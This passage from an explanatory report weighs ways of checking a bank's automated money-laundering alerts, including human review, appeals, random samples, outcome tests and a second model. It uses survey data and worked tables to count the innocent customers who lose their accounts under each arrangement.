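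A Dutch survey found more people willing to object. Of the respondents who said an organisation had made an unfavourable decision about them that it could not explain, 44% complained to that organisation, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026). The question did not ask whether software had made the decision. The research firm Invior ran the survey for the Dutch regulator in April 2025, and the regulator published it a year later. Only 15% of the people invited completed it, and people who answer long questionnaires about data protection may be more likely than most to complain.

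The table applies these rates to the 19,980 innocent customers.

| Source of the rates | Share who appeal | Share of appeals that succeed | Innocent customers still without accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 20% | 90% | 16,384 |
| Dutch survey, with an assumed success rate | 44% | 90% | 12,068 |
| US Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 18,126 |
| UK ombudsman, 2023/24 | 1% | 36% | 19,908 |

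Even at the Dutch complaint rate, six times as many innocent people lose their accounts as under careful review in advance. The British row overstates how many people get their accounts back, since the ombudsman often awards money without reopening the account.

### Why so few people appeal

In the Dutch survey, 37% of the 1,480 respondents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. The same share believed they had a right not to be "treated by a computer", which does not exist and which the researchers had included as a trap. By contrast, 81% knew that they could have their data corrected or deleted.

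Among those who had received an unexplained decision, 39% did not complain to anyone. Of these, 31% did not know they could complain, 27% did not know where or how, and 18% saw no point. A further 20% did not think the matter serious enough, so the system did not necessarily fail everyone who stayed silent.

People also fail to recognise when software has affected a decision. The survey described someone who waits years for social housing and is never invited to a viewing, though others in the same position are. Only 36% of respondents thought an algorithm was a likely cause. The scenario came from a real case, in which a man called Jason requested his data and learned that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him.

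Publicity seems to help people with valid complaints come forward. Grampian Online's *Debanking complaints surge 44% as businesses hit by account closures* reports that complaints to the UK ombudsman about closed accounts rose by 44% in 2023/24, and that the share it upheld rose from around 27%. The increase followed the politician Nigel Farage's public dispute with the bank Coutts over his account, and the ombudsman's chief executive told Parliament that media interest was a likely reason for the extra complaints. The rise in the share upheld suggests that some people with strong cases had previously kept quiet, although banks may also have begun treating customers worse.

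To appeal, a person also needs to know what to dispute. In draft guidance of April 2026, the Dutch regulator describes explanations as a way for people to check the data and challenge the decision, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*. If a bank tells the caterer in Leeds only that she failed its risk checks, she can't tell what to correct.

Advance notice could solve part of the problem by letting customers appeal while their accounts still work. The UK rules that entitle customers to reasons for a closure also require 90 days' notice. But the exceptions for financial crime apply to the notice too, and Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account* reports that providers can choose whether to apply the rules to contracts agreed before 28 April 2026.

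Review on appeal also requires the customer to act first. The employee who handles the appeal answers for that case, but unless a manager decides to check, nobody reviews the thousands of closures that customers never challenge.

### Random samples and outcome tests

A bank can investigate a random sample of those closures. In the earlier example, investigating 400 closures took about 200 hours.

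The Dutch regulator recommends sampling for another reason. It said in the *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) that adding a random sample to fraud detection can help an organisation monitor discrimination and measure how efficient its selection is. Software that sends inspectors mainly to one neighbourhood will find most of its fraud there, which will seem to confirm that the software was right. Inspecting people chosen at random gives the organisation other results to compare with the software's.

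Outcome tests compare how often alerts about different groups prove correct. Suppose investigators check 500 alerts about customers born abroad and find 10 launderers, then check 500 about other customers and find 40. The software is probably flagging customers born abroad on weaker evidence. The gap could have another cause, such as launderers in the two groups behaving differently, but it gives the bank a reason to investigate.

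Random sampling is much weaker at finding launderers whom the software missed. Only 50 of the 979,070 people the million-customer bank did not flag are launderers, so a random sample of 1,000 of them has about a 5% chance of including one. In a benefit scheme where 2% of claims are wrong, a sample of the same size would include about 20 wrong claims.

A test result protects customers outside the sample only if the bank has to act on it. Jagtiani and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what the bank will do. In their plan, an AI tool that does no better than the old process within four weeks automatically becomes read-only, and staff go back to deciding by hand until it is fixed. Their hypothetical bank has trouble with international transfers and restricts the tool to domestic ones. Each model has a named owner who reports its errors to a monthly executive committee, so one person has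 to explain a bad result even though no one reviewed the affected customers' cases.

### A second model that checks the first

A bank can use a second model instead of a person to check the first model's alerts, and close an account only if both flag it. If the second model is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are unrelated, it would repeat only about 400 of the 19,980 wrong alerts and confirm about 900 of the 950 correct ones. That is far better than the careful reviewer's results, and it takes no analyst time.

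The calculation does not hold if the models make the same mistakes. If the second repeats 80% of the first one's wrong alerts, 15,984 innocent people lose their accounts, and the bank can cite the two models' agreement against each of them. The second model protects innocent customers better than the careful reviewer only if it repeats fewer than one in ten of the wrong alerts.

When both models learn from the same records, they are likely to make the same mistakes. Jagtiani and colleagues cite the American property company Zillow, which bought homes to resell and used several models to value them, set bids and time the sales. The models had all learned from a period of rapidly rising prices. When the market slowed in 2021, they erred in the same direction, and Zillow stopped buying homes to resell after a quarterly loss of $328 million. The researchers conclude that fraud models trained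 on the same history will miss the same new kinds of fraud.

The comparison with Zillow is loose, because its models were successive steps in one process and none was meant to check another, but the reasoning still applies to the caterer. A second model that reads the data company's merged record will also flag her as a fraudster. To catch the mistake, it would need different information, such as her date of birth from the bank's own files.

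The researchers propose that banks treat disagreement between models as a sign of uncertainty and send those cases to a person. In the example, two independent models disagree about some 19,600 of the 20,930 alerts, so the bank would save little review time. If the second model repeats 80% of the first model's mistakes, they disagree about only 4,000. A second model that shares more of the first model's mistakes therefore saves more review time but catches fewer errors, so a bank should measure how often the models make the same mistake before it counts the savings.

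Using a second model to check the first does not count as human intervention under EU law, though in Brazil a model could carry out the review a customer requests. It also gives the customer no one new to hold responsible. If the bank buys the models from different vendors, each vendor can blame the other, and the manager who approved both models has to answer for them.

### The same bank under each arrangement

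The table uses the rates assumed above. The launderers who keep their accounts include the 50 whom the software never flagged.

| Arrangement | Hours of review | Innocent customers who lose accounts | Launderers who keep accounts | Who has to explain a wrong closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 19,980 | 50 | Manager who approved the software |
| Careful review of every alert | 10,465 | 1,998 | 145 | Reviewer, and the manager who set the workload |
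| Software clears 10,000 low-scoring alerts; a person decides the rest | 5,465 | 1,001 | 172 | Reviewer, and the manager who set the workload |
| Automatic hold, then careful review | 10,465 | 1,998, and 17,982 others face a temporary hold | 145 | Reviewer who had to decide before the hold expired |
| Review on appeal | 2,093 | 16,384 | 69 | Manager, or the reviewer if the customer appealed |
| Random sample of 400 closures | 200 | About 19,640 | 52 | Owner of the model |
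| Second model, unrelated mistakes | 0 | About 400 | 98 | Manager who approved both models |
| Second model, repeats 80% of mistakes | 0 | 15,984 | 98 | Manager who approved both models |

The table counts accounts, not money, so the hold looks no better than ordinary review. While 20,930 files wait for a reviewer, launderers and fraudsters can empty their accounts unless something stops them. A bank can also combine the arrangements, for example by letting software close the weakest alerts, holding only the payments it could not recover, and checking a sample of the alerts that nobody read.
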